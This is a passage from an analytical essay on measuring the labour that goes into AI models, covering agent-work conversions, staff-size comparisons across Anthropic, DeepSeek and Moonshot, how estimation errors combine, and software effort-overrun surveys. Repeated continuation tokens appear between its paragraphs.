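Agents also do work that may be useful but that nobody would have paid a person to do. More than a quarter of what OpenAI's business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding, according to the June report. A recruiter might ask an agent for a small program that would take an engineer five hours, but without the agent, the recruiter would probably have used a spreadsheet. If a third of the invented team's completed tasks were like this, agents would have replaced 5.2 engineer-years instead of 7.8.

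In a few cases, one can see directly what the agents replaced. Some OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to spend the time on other improvements. If three engineers had each spent two hours a week on these sessions, cancelling them would save about 0.15 engineer-years a year, which is small but based on time that people actually used to spend.

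**Cost** is useful for budgets because it puts people and agents in the same unit. A median cost of $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over a 250-day year. That would pay for nearly two engineers at Cottier and colleagues' figure of $330,000 a year, but less than half of one average Anthropic employee at the $1.28 million a year implied by the company's accounts. The equivalent number of engineers therefore depends heavily on whose pay the estimator uses, and it falls when agents get cheaper, even if they do more work.

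Mink points out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that list prices also differ from what agents cost OpenAI to run. List prices are closer to what the company could have charged customers for the same computing, though it might not have found buyers for all of it.

The $600,000 is October's daily rate multiplied by a full year of working days, not what the median researcher used over the previous year. If use had doubled every month up to $2,400 a day in October, the total for the twelve months would have been about $100,000. Growth was probably slower at first, which would make the true total somewhat higher.

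OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they valued agents. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, so agents add about 0.67 of a worker for each person who remains. For the team of ten, that is 6.7 engineer-years. This is close to the human-time figure of 7.8, but partly by coincidence, because the tasks were invented. The trade was also hypothetical, and after only three months a team might not yet miss the colleagues it gave up.

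### "It would have taken a team years"

Claims about agents' work often compare it with the work of a hypothetical human team. In 2026 GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in the programming language Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer led most of the work with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

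The engineer is well placed to judge, knowing the program better than any outsider. But people who have just finished an impressive project may overestimate how hard it would have been without AI tools, and GitHub sells the kind of tool the project relied on.

"A whole team" is also vague. If it means six people, the estimate is 6 to 12 engineer-years. The lead engineer's three and a half months equal about 0.3 engineer-years, and five colleagues each working a fifth of their time over the same period would add another 0.3. On these assumptions, people did about 0.6 engineer-years of work and agents saved between 5.4 and 11.4. The cost method gives a far smaller number, since $120,000 would pay for about 0.36 engineer-years at $330,000 each.

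A quick check is to divide the number of lines in the program by the size of the imagined team. Six people would each have to write about 267 lines a day to produce 800,000 lines in two years of 250 working days, or about 533 a day to do it in one year, while also testing and reviewing everything. Either the team would have been larger than six, or it would have written a shorter program. People who write code by hand have good reason to keep it short, so the number of lines that agents produce can exaggerate how much work they replaced.

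The simplest way for GitHub to test the claim would be to compare the project with earlier rewrites its engineers did by hand, using recorded hours rather than predicted ones. It could also pick a few parts of the program at random, pay engineers to rewrite them without agents, and scale up the time. Asking experienced engineers elsewhere for an estimate would be cheaper, as long as they saw only the old program and didn't know how long the rewrite took. None of these tests would show whether GitHub would have approved the project if engineers had to do it by hand. If it would have kept the old software instead, the agents produced a new program without saving any labour.

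### Activity and finished products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match the extra activity, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If activity rises from 100 to 280 and releases from 100 to 130, each release takes more than twice as much activity as before. Anyone estimating labour from the amount of code would conclude that the workforce had nearly tripled.

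Releases may have become larger or better, in which case 30% understates the gain, though we might then expect more downloads. A more likely explanation for much of the gap is that writing code was only part of the job. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and make sure it works, and agents speed up some of these steps less than others.

AI developers face the same problem. Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025, but this does not mean that the researcher's output rose fiftyfold. OpenAI's September report also shows that researchers who run experiments were each running more of them, but the company had more computing power by then, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate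 to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

The best available evidence on results is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's broader conclusion as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

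If an agent-workday were worth as much as a human workday, OpenAI's research labour in August would have been 4.1 times what its staff could supply alone. A doubling of progress at Anthropic doesn't support treating the two kinds of workday as equal, but it doesn't rule that out either. The companies differ, and progress also depends on computing power, so four times the labour need not bring four times the progress. METR's assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

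### Reporting people and agents separately

No method of converting between human and agent work is reliable enough to justify combining them in a single total. An estimate should therefore give human effort in engineer-years and list agent effort separately, in the unit originally used to measure it. Estimators who convert one into the other should state the conversion rate next to the result so that readers can replace it.

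For a hypothetical model that 200 full-time people built over eight months, with an average of 1.2 agent-workdays per human workday, the entry could look like this:

| | Effort | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 133 engineer-years | all technical staff, including time spent supervising agents |
| Agents | 160 agent-years of running time | subagents and failed work; use outside the main coding tools is missing |
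| Conversion, if needed | 1 agent-hour = 8 minutes of human work | completed tasks only, from estimated task lengths |

The estimate of eight minutes of human work per agent-hour comes from the team of ten, whose agents ran for 57 agent-years and completed 7.8 engineer-years of tasks. At that rate, agents add about 21 engineer-years, for a total of about 155. If an agent-hour equals 30 minutes of human work instead, the total would be 213. The figure without agents, 133, is enough for estimating how many people the developer needed.

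## Comparing developers on the same basis

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has about 300 employees, while Anthropic has 5,300. Comparisons like this support a popular claim that some Chinese and start-up teams build models close to the best with a small fraction of the people. Both of these figures cover the whole company, but the best available figures for several other developers do not.

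### The best figure for each developer

Moonshot's headcount seems to have been stable through 2026. Liu Mo (2026), whom the company let into its offices to write for the Chinese magazine Renwu, reported just over 300 employees in March. *DeepSeek今年将扩招到1000人* (2026), an Ifeng (凤凰网) article about the growth of Moonshot's rival DeepSeek, also gave about 300 in September and added that Moonshot had not expanded after the success of its Kimi K3 model. Both figures may come from the company, so their agreement doesn't make the number more certain. For Zhipu, the Ifeng article quotes a headcount of 883 from the company's 2025 prospectus and an outside estimate of about 1,000 for 2026.

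| Developer | Figure | Date | What it counts | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,300 | September 2026 | whole company | press report on its listing documents |
| OpenAI | 770 | 2023 | whole company | press |
| Google DeepMind | 3,295 | 2025 | names on the Gemini 2.5 report | author list |
| Meta | about 557 | 2024 | names on the Llama 3 report | contributor list |
| xAI | 1,500 | September 2025 | data annotators only | press |
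| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 883 | 2025 | whole company | prospectus, quoted in the press |
| DeepSeek | 465 | September 2026 | research and engineering names on one report | author list |
| Moonshot | about 300 | September 2026 | whole company | press |

Ranking the developers by these figures would be misleading. xAI would come third, although its figure leaves out every researcher and predates the dismissal of at least 500 of the annotators. OpenAI would come fifth based on a three-year-old figure, but in March 2026 it was advertising roughly 700 jobs, almost as many as its whole staff in 2023.

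Meta's figure is also out of date, because the company has since hired heavily for its new Superintelligence Labs. xAI's research team has been losing people. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two co-founders and at least six other researchers left within a few weeks early in the year, by which time half the founding team had gone. Losing eight people can set a small research group back by months, even though it hardly changes the headcount.

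Mistral and MiniMax are missing from the table. A short search found no dated headcount for Mistral with a traceable source. The best place to look for MiniMax's headcount is its prospectus. The search also found no open developer that publishes both its team's working time and its total cost. The Allen Institute for AI comes close with Olmo 3, but reports only machine time.

### How many people work at DeepSeek

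Published figures for DeepSeek range from 160 people to nearly 600. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek 'clearly not interested' in scaling up*, which cites the Financial Times, describes a team of 160 some time after January 2025. *DeepSeek Before V4*, an online summary of another article, gives about 200 people, at least 100 of them researchers. A person close to the company told Jiang (姜, 2026) in June 2026 that staff had never exceeded 200 and that more than half worked on algorithms (*DeepSeek成立以来规模最大扩招，意味着什么？*).

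DeepSeek's own author lists are hard to reconcile with the supposed maximum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on the models it released in April, names 270 people under "Research & Engineering" and 48 under "Business & Compliance". It marks ten of the 270 as having left, which leaves 308 people, about 50% more than that maximum. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026) rounds the research and engineering group up to "nearly 300".

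Interns may account for some of the excess, since DeepSeek accepts them for every job it advertised in June. The list may also include staff of High-Flyer, the hedge fund that DeepSeek grew out of, or the person who spoke to Jiang may have been repeating an old number. An estimator can't tell which explanations are right, so it is safest to run the calculation with both figures.

Five months later the list had nearly doubled. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) names 591 people, 465 under research and engineering and 126 under business and compliance. Hiring probably explains much of the increase. On 25 June DeepSeek announced that it would at least double every department, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026), and an investor told Ifeng that the company was aiming for 1,000 people by the end of the year. Anyone who joined in July could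 have spent little more than two months on the September model, so counting all 465 for the whole development period would greatly overstate the effort.

These lists seem to cover almost the whole company, so a guess about how the company divided its time is more useful here than the usual guess of 20% of a full-time job per contributor. People who have left should count towards an estimate of effort, because they did some of the work, but not towards a current headcount.

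The two categories are only a rough guide to who is technical. Six names listed under research and engineering in April are under business and compliance in September. Moving six people out of 270 changes the technical total by about 2%, far less than the uncertainty about the size of the company.

### Three developers on one basis

To compare Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot, we assume that each developed one model over the nine months to the end of September 2026. We count technical employees who work on the model, but not salespeople, data annotators, AI agents or people who build data centres, such as those DeepSeek has been advertising for in Ulanqab in northern China.

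The first adjustment replaces the latest headcount with an average over the nine months. Assuming steady hiring, as before, Anthropic's average was 3,975. DeepSeek's average was 200 if Jiang's source was right, or about 445 if the April and September author lists, excluding people who had left, represent its staff. Moonshot's figure stays at 300.

The second adjustment removes non-technical staff. For Anthropic, the earlier guesses that 25% or 40% of staff are technical give 994 to 1,590 people. On DeepSeek's April list, 84% of those still at the company worked in research and engineering. Applying that share to 200 people gives 169 technical staff, while averaging the number of research and engineering names on the two lists gives 358. Moonshot publishes no breakdown, so its range runs from 50% of its staff to 85%, which is roughly DeepSeek's share.

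The third adjustment, for the fraction of technical time that went on this one model, rests on guesswork. The table uses 15% to 30% for Anthropic, as before, and 40% to 80% for the two smaller companies, on the assumption that they have fewer other projects. Multiplying by 0.75 years then gives engineer-years:

| Step | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount usually quoted | 5,300 | 200 | 300 |
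| Average over nine months | 3,975 | 200–445 | 300 |
| Technical staff | 994–1,590 | 169–358 | 150–255 |
| Full-time equivalents on the model | 149–477 | 68–286 | 60–204 |
| Engineer-years | 112–358 | 51–215 | 45–153 |

Anthropic's quoted headcount is 26 times DeepSeek's and 18 times Moonshot's. If we take the geometric mean as the middle of each range, which suits ranges that come from multiplying guesses, Anthropic has about five times DeepSeek's technical staff and six times Moonshot's. For engineer-years on one model, the ratios fall to about 1.9 and 2.4, and all three developers' ranges overlap.

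The first two adjustments have some evidence behind them. Anthropic has been hiring heavily in sales, and DeepSeek's author lists are public. There is much less evidence for the last adjustment, the fraction of technical time each company gave to the model. If all three gave the same fraction, the gaps would stay at five and six times. The row for technical staff doesn't depend on this guess, so it is the better one for comparing the companies' overall research capacity.

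If Zhipu has the same technical shares as Moonshot, its 883 to 1,000 people include 440 to 850 technical staff, more than the estimates for either of the other Chinese companies. Grouping Chinese developers together is therefore a poor way to compare team sizes.

### What small teams do differently

Moonshot promotes the small-team claim itself. According to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad*, the company often says internally that it builds globally competitive models with about 1% of the computing resources of its largest rivals.

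A small company can save labour by doing fewer things. In 2025, DeepSeek was reportedly concentrating on new models instead of pursuing revenue, so it needed few salespeople or support staff for business customers. According to Ifeng, it had also long underinvested in post-training, the labour-intensive later stages of training, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, considered this a job for large companies.

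Some of DeepSeek's apparent efficiency may therefore have come from skipping work that its rivals were doing. Users would have noticed this mainly in tasks that depend on that work. The company is now hiring to make up for the work it skipped.

DeepSeek's hiring plans are evidence against a general rule that small teams are enough. Tao (2026), in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*, reports that none of the roughly 150 jobs DeepSeek opened in September was in AI research. Cui Tianyi, who leads the team behind the company's coding agent, explained that sharp increases in data, machines, training tasks and users were making its systems far more complex. A few dozen researchers may find a better design, but running it for millions of people takes many engineers. Most of these engineers' work falls outside the labour counted for a single model, so a company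 can grow quickly without putting much more labour into each release.

Moonshot is a better example than DeepSeek of a team that has stayed small. DeepSeek's September report rates V4.1-Flash about equal to Moonshot's Kimi K3 on reasoning, though DeepSeek had far more people by then. DeepSeek made this comparison itself, and it covers only some of the models' abilities.

Small teams may also spend less time on coordination. DeepSeek's research team has only two levels, Liang and everyone else, according to *DeepSeek Before V4*, and researchers can attend most other teams' weekly meetings. Jiang's source described more than a hundred people sharing a single technical document that showed what everyone was doing. These arrangements plausibly save time, but nobody has measured how much, and they would be hard to maintain in a team of 1,000.

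Engineer-years don't count overtime, so they could hide a difference in effort between developers. If Moonshot's 300 people worked 60 hours a week, they would put in as many hours as 450 people working 40, but still count as 300. These hours are hypothetical, as a short search found no recorded hours for Moonshot or DeepSeek.

The evidence on talent is mixed. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart (2026) of the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, studied the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Their median citation count was 681, up from 249 for a smaller group a year earlier, though part of the rise reflects the attention DeepSeek's own papers attracted in 2025. Thirty-one people are credited on all seven papers. A core team that stays together doesn't have to relearn its systems for each new model, which could plausibly save a small company labour.

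But larger companies have excellent researchers too, and they can pay more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts pay for junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Its author thinks the richest developers probably have the best people. Citations aren't enough to confirm or refute this, because leading companies leave much of their work unpublished.

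The pay gap also affects estimates of staff numbers based on company accounts. A budget of $35 million would pay for 100 junior researchers at the American rate and 175 to 350 at DeepSeek's, so an estimator who applied American pay to a Chinese company's accounts would undercount its staff.

### Work that other people did

A small team's headcount omits work that people elsewhere contributed to its model. Published research is the most familiar kind. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* credits YOCO, an earlier design by other researchers, as the inspiration for splitting the model in two to reduce computation. The model's image-reading component builds on the Vision Transformer, another published design. For post-training, DeepSeek reports "no algorithmic innovation", only well-established methods that it had already used for V4.

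Borrowing explains little of the gap between companies if they all do it. Anthropic and OpenAI read the same papers and use much of the same free software, and larger companies can copy DeepSeek's published methods. Borrowing affects the comparison only when the follower gets more from the leader than the leader gets back, which is most likely when the leader has a better model that the follower can use.

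A developer can, for example, train its model on large numbers of answers from a rival's model, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from interactions with Claude. By comparison, about 4 billion were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to other models.

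Epoch AI describes the results when researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, on R1's answers. R1 scored 79.8% on competition mathematics problems, while the largest of these Qwen versions scored 72.6% and the smallest 28.9%. A team that did this would start with two finished models, one to supply the answers and one to train, so its own working hours would include almost none of the labour that went into either.

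Nobody has a sensible way to convert those answers into engineer-years. One person writing 4 billion tokens by hand, at a generous 1,000 words an hour, would need about 1,700 years of full-time work, but no developer would have commissioned that. The follower has saved whatever it would otherwise have spent on annotators, experts and engineers to produce good enough examples. The amount saved depends on what alternatives it had, which outsiders can't see.

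The accusation also doesn't show how much any of the three companies depended on Claude. Epoch AI points out that models generally learn to reason in varied situations by trial and error, so a follower still has to build practice environments and run the training itself. DeepSeek's September report describes large automated systems for producing practice tasks. Such systems need many engineers of the kind the company was hiring that month.

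A parent company can also do part of the work. DeepSeek's headcount would not reflect any clusters or software that engineers at its older parent, High-Flyer, had built by 2023. Google DeepMind likewise relies on Google for chips, data centres and salespeople.

The work done by AI agents is another hidden difference between developers. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a survey of 85 DeepSeek developers and researchers who had used the new model as a coding agent in their daily work. Just over half said it was ready to be their main coding model. DeepSeek was therefore using agents for its own work by April, but it hasn't published how long they ran or how many tasks they completed, so nobody can compare this labour with OpenAI's.

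### Why a later model takes less labour

Epoch AI's essay examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up by inventing better methods faster, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs. The essay is about saving computing power, but copying methods and training on outputs can also save labour.

A developer that knows another has solved a problem can avoid some of the failed attempts. Suppose a leading developer tries eight approaches, spending 10 engineer-years on each, or 80 in total, and one succeeds. A follower that learns from a paper which approach worked might need 10 engineer-years to build it and 5 more to work out details the paper leaves out. If the leader reveals only that the problem has a solution, the follower may have to try three approaches, for 30 engineer-years. These smaller totals would not mean that the follower's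 engineers are better.

Real cases fit this pattern. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite having little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers released their own within months, sometimes using several times less computing power for training. Some may already have been working on the idea, in which case they learned less from OpenAI than the timing suggests.

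A developer that repeats its own work, as OpenAI could with GPT-4, saves even more than a rival repeating it would. Researchers who change employers take some of their former employer's knowledge with them, but they move in both directions, so this doesn't always help the smaller company.

MiniMax's and Zhipu's heavy spending on experiments suggests that copying doesn't eliminate research. Epoch AI notes that even a follower that instantly understood a new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved on. Its author tentatively thinks that training on rivals' outputs could reduce the computing power needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The saving in labour could be larger or smaller.

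Having fewer chips may also keep a team small. Much of a research team's work is running experiments, so a company with a tenth of the chips can't usefully employ as many people to plan and interpret them. Readers can't tell from a headcount alone whether a team of 300 needs no more people or lacks the computing power to employ them.

Comparing labour also requires a definition of "near-frontier". DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on standard tests of coding and office work but trails the largest ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. Epoch AI warns that models trained on other models' outputs may do better on popular tests than in general use. If a developer reaches 95% of the leader's score with half the labour, the leader may have needed the other half to achieve the remaining 5%.

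### How much of the gap is real

Moonshot almost certainly has far fewer technical staff than Anthropic. Even if all 300 of its employees were technical, they would equal less than 8% of Anthropic's average staff of 3,975. Under any reasonable definition of technical work, an AI developer's technical share would be higher than that. DeepSeek also has fewer technical staff than Anthropic, but the claim that it has under 200 employees is hard to reconcile with its own author lists.

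It is much less certain whether either company puts less labour into a single model, because nobody outside the companies knows what share of technical time each model gets. A Moonshot model that took nine months can't have required more than 300 × 0.75 = 225 engineer-years from the company's own staff, but that is within the range for Anthropic. On the middle estimates, if Moonshot gave 80% of its technical time to one model, Anthropic could match that effort with about 12% of its own.

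The small teams also look less unusual when compared with the leading developers' earlier teams. OpenAI probably had around 300 employees in 2022, when it finished training GPT-4. Based on the model's contributor list, GPT-4 took an estimated 85 to 145 engineer-years of work over 18 months. The estimate for a Moonshot model in 2026 is 45 to 153 engineer-years. Moonshot's engineers had better chips, better software, AI agents and four more years of published research than OpenAI's had, so they could build a far more capable model with a similar amount of work.

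## How large the errors are and how to check a figure

The overlapping ranges for Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot all come from multiplying guesses. The possible error in each result depends on how uncertain each guess is and whether the errors in the guesses are correlated.

### How errors combine

Suppose an estimator thinks the FTE fraction may be too high or too low by a factor of 4, and the number of people and the development period by a factor of 1.5 each. If all three were off by the full amount in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9. This rarely happens when the errors are independent, because they often partly cancel, as when the fraction is too high and the period is too short.

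For independent errors that add, the standard rule is to square each one, sum the squares and take the square root. Engineer-years come from multiplication, but logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the rule works on the logarithms of the factors:

$$\log F = \sqrt{(\log F_f)^2 + (\log F_N)^2 + (\log F_T)^2}$$

Here $F$ is the error factor of the result, and $F_f$, $F_N$ and $F_T$ are the factors for the FTE fraction, the number of people and the period. In base 10, log 4 is 0.602 and log 1.5 is 0.176. The squares of the three logs are 0.362, 0.031 and 0.031, which add up to 0.424. The square root of that sum is 0.651, so $F$ is 10 to the power of 0.651, or about 4.5. The rule assumes that an estimate is as likely to be double the true value as half of it. All the factors must also describe the same kind of range, such as a 90% interval.

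For GPT-4, 284 contributors at 20% for 18 months gave 85 engineer-years. The table shows how much better information would narrow that estimate:

| What the estimator knows | Error factor | Range for GPT-4, engineer-years |
|---|---|---|
| fraction within a factor of 4, people and period within 1.5 | 4.5 | 19–380 |
| the same, but people and period exactly | 4.0 | 21–340 |
| fraction within a factor of 2, people and period within 1.5 | 2.5 | 35–210 |
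| fraction within a factor of 2, people and period exactly | 2.0 | 43–170 |

The FTE fraction accounts for 85% of the sum under the square root in the first row, so finding one former team member who could say how people divided their time might halve the error. Weeks spent confirming start dates and removing duplicate names would barely change the range.

The range of 112 to 358 engineer-years for Anthropic came from multiplying all the low guesses together and then all the high ones. If the guesses about the technical share of staff and their time on the model were independent 90% intervals, the square-root rule would give about 130 to 300. But the two guesses are probably related, because a broader definition of "technical" implies a lower share of time on the model. Their errors then offset each other, and the true range may be narrower still. Errors can also reinforce each other. Someone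 who underestimates the size of the project will tend to guess too few people, too little of their time and too short a period, which moves the error in the first example from 4.5 towards 9.

### When one misjudgement affects every name

A contributor-list estimate applies its FTE fraction to hundreds of people. Cottier and colleagues gave this fraction a 90% interval of 5% to 80%. If that interval describes a single average fraction for all 284 GPT-4 contributors, the 90% interval for the total runs from 284 × 0.05 = 14 to 284 × 0.8 = 227 full-time workers.

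A computer program could instead draw a separate fraction for each name and add them up. High draws then cancel low ones, and the total hardly varies. In a log-normal distribution with this interval, the logarithm of the fraction has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 4}{1.645} \approx 0.843$$

because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its middle. The average fraction is $0.2 \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$, or 28.5%, and the standard deviation of one person's fraction is about 29%. For 284 people the expected total is 284 × 0.285 = 81 full-time workers, with a standard deviation of √284 × 0.29 = 4.9. The 90% interval is therefore 81 ± 8, or 73 to 89.

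That precision depends on knowing how contributors' shares were distributed, which outsiders don't. They can't tell whether the average contributor gave 10% or 40% of their time, and a mistake about the average affects all 284 people in the same direction, a problem that a longer list doesn't fix. Drawing a separate share for each of the 3,295 people listed as authors in the Gemini 2.5 report would give 913 to 967 full-time workers, a margin of 3%, although that list contains less information about people's work than GPT-4's credits do.

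A sounder calculation uses one uncertain average for the whole team, with individual differences around it. If the average of 28.5% could be wrong by a factor of 2, the total for GPT-4 could be anywhere from about 40 to 160. Individual differences add a factor of only 1.1. Combining the two with the square-root rule gives a factor of 2.01, so the estimator can ignore individual differences and concentrate on the average.

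Separate draws also assign about 8 of the 284 people more than 100% of a full-time job on GPT-4, which is impossible. Capping them at one full-time job lowers the expected total from 81 to 77.

Cottier and colleagues write only that they sampled workloads "for each contributor", which leaves unclear whether they drew a separate value for each person. If they did, their intervals for staff costs would leave out most of the uncertainty about how much time people gave. Anyone who reuses those intervals should check the published code to see which calculation they ran.

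### Testing estimates against known costs

Checking an estimate against a known answer teaches an estimator more than calculating its uncertainty. Cottier and colleagues found known computing costs for OPT-175B and for BLOOM, an open model of similar size that a research collaboration trained with the help of a public grant. The researchers estimated each cost from the price of renting the same chips, and again from the value the hardware lost during training plus the energy it used.

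| Model | Cost from developers' information | Estimate from rental prices | Estimate from hardware value and energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | $1.98 million | $1.5 million (25% too low) | $0.7 million (65% too low) |
| BLOOM | about $1.2 million | $1.99 million (66% too high) | $0.8 million (33% too low) |

The rental method was closer for OPT-175B and the hardware method was closer for BLOOM, so the test doesn't show which is better. The largest error was a factor of 2.8 ($0.7 million against $1.98 million). That is within the study's 90% interval for a single estimate of this kind, which runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate.

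The "known" costs are uncertain too. For OPT-175B, the researchers multiplied 793.5 hours of training by an approximate rate of $2,500 an hour from Meta's logbook. For BLOOM, they assigned 37% of the €3 million grant to the final training run, because that run used 37% of the project's energy. BLOOM's web page lists the computing cost, including preliminary experiments, as $2 million to $5 million. Applying the same 37% to that range would give $0.7 million to $1.9 million, which includes the hardware estimate and ends just below the rental estimate.

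The paper reports no such test for staff costs, and its table of uncertainties has no row for them. The researchers say they need more data on how companies develop AI before they can recommend making the method that includes staff the default.

### A project that estimated its own staff time

Testing a staff estimate requires a model with both a list of the people who worked on it and a figure for their working time. StarCoder, a model for writing code, nearly meets both conditions. BigCode, an open collaboration led by the software company ServiceNow and by Hugging Face, which hosts open models, released it in May 2023. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the two companies' employees contributed the equivalent of six full-time workers for the duration of the project. Volunteers contributed at least as much again.

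BigCode announced the project on 26 September 2022 and released StarCoder on 4 May 2023, just over seven months later. Twelve full-time workers over that period come to about 7 engineer-years. ServiceNow staff had spent several months collecting code before the announcement. If all six employees had worked for four months beforehand, the total would be about 9 engineer-years.

BigCode had 675 participants on the day of the release. If each worked 20% of a full-time job, they would equal 135 full-time workers, eleven times the project's minimum of 12. Even at 5% each, the bottom of Cottier and colleagues' interval, the total would be 34. Volunteers would have had to do more than four and a half times as much work as the employees to reach 34. The minimum of 12 corresponds to an average of less than 2% of a full-time job per participant.

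This is a harsh test, because BigCode counts anyone who joined the collaboration as a "participant", and its chat channels also included guest experts invited for particular discussions. BigCode's participants are more like the 428 people listed under "Contributors" in the first Gemini report, to whom Cottier and colleagues assigned about 1% each, than like the people credited for GPT-4. The author lists of BigCode's research papers would provide a fairer test of the 20% assumption.

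The figure of six full-time workers is also an estimate, not a sum of timesheets. It covers the whole project, including a large public dataset of code and a smaller model called SantaCoder, so StarCoder alone took less work. But it leaves out crowd workers, who received $39,000 for labelling private information in the data. At a hypothetical $10 an hour, that would pay for 3,900 hours, or about 2 engineer-years, which is more than half of what the employees contributed between the announcement and the release.

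OPT-175B and BLOOM are good places to look for more cases. Meta published a logbook of OPT-175B's training, and public funders such as BLOOM's often require an account of staff costs. Commercial developers face little pressure to provide one. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about successive models, includes an indicator for development duration that covers only the elapsed time and hardware hours of the final training run, so a developer can meet it without revealing how many people were working.

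### What software projects show about effort estimates

Software engineering has far more data on estimates of effort. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, compared ten surveys, which first appeared between 1984 and 2002. They concluded that 60% to 80% of projects run over budget or schedule and that the average overrun in cost and effort is probably 30% to 40%. The table shows five of the surveys under the names the review uses:

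| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jenkins, 1984, United States | managers at 23 large organisations, interviewed about 72 projects | median cost overrun 34% |
| Phan, 1988, United States | 191 of 827 professionals | average cost overrun 33% |
| Heemstra, 1989, Netherlands | 598 of 2,659 organisations | 70% of projects over budget |
| Bergeron, 1992, Canada | 89 replies to 374 questionnaires | average cost overrun 33%; 58% of projects more than 20% over |
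| Standish, 1994, United States | 365 respondents | average cost overrun 89% |

The last figure is the best known and the least trustworthy. The Standish Group, a consultancy, refused to tell the reviewers how it had chosen its sample, calling this a business secret. Its questionnaire also seems to have had no option for projects that finished early, so respondents may have had to report them as overruns of less than 20%.

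None of the ten surveys used a random sample. The response rates given in the review range from 22.5% to 51.4%, and managers who reported on their own projects may have played down the overruns. Still, three surveys by different researchers found overruns of 33% or 34%. In a later overview, republished by InfoQ as *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, Magne Jørgensen puts the average overrun at around 30% and finds that estimation accuracy has changed little since the 1980s.

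Large projects may overrun more often. In the Dutch survey, 55% of projects above 200 person-months ran more than 10% over, compared with 28% of all projects. Two hundred person-months is about 17 engineer-years, much less than any of the estimates for GPT-4. But Jenkins found that overruns were equally common in projects of all sizes.

These surveys compare insiders' plans with what happened later, whereas an outsider estimating the labour behind GPT-4 is looking back at a finished model. Delays and changes of plan are a large part of why forecasts are too low, and the outsider doesn't have to foresee them, so there is no reason to add a third to every outside estimate. But the insiders were wrong by a third on average even though they knew who would be on the team and roughly how much time those people would spend on the project. An outsider who lacks that information and claims to be within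 30% is probably overconfident.

The overruns are more directly useful for judging plans. A government that expects its national model to take 60 engineer-years should plan for around 80. They also apply to estimates of work that never took place, such as the GitHub engineer's estimate of how long a team would once have needed for the Copilot rewrite. Engineers usually underestimate projects they haven't done, which would partly offset the reasons to think that figure is too high.

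Memory is a separate source of error, and comparing plans with outcomes doesn't measure it. An executive's remark about a past project usually rests on recollection, as does a researcher's answer to "how much of last year did you spend on this model?" A developer that logs working time could measure the error by asking 50 engineers what share of their year they spent on a model, before showing them the logs. The team total would still be fairly accurate if overestimates and underestimates roughly cancelled out, but if most engineers overestimated their time on a famous project, the error would affect the whole total, just as a wrong FTE fraction does.

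More elaborate formulas are unlikely to help much. *Estimation of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) reviewed 16 studies comparing experts' judgement with formal models, and the experts were more accurate on average in ten. For an AI model, asking someone who has managed a comparable project to estimate people's time would probably help more than adding terms to the equation.

### Six steps for checking a published figure

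1. **Find the original statement.** Later reports often drop qualifications, and five articles that repeat one announcement amount to one source.
2. **Identify the unit.** "A team of 50" could mean a headcount, 50 contributors or 50 full-time equivalents, and none of these is a number of engineer-years until someone supplies a period.
3. **Reconstruct the boundary.** List the people, tasks and months that the figure includes, then look for work that the model needed and the list lacks.
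4. **Look for the speaker's interest.** It doesn't show that a figure is wrong, but it suggests which way an ambiguous one may lean.
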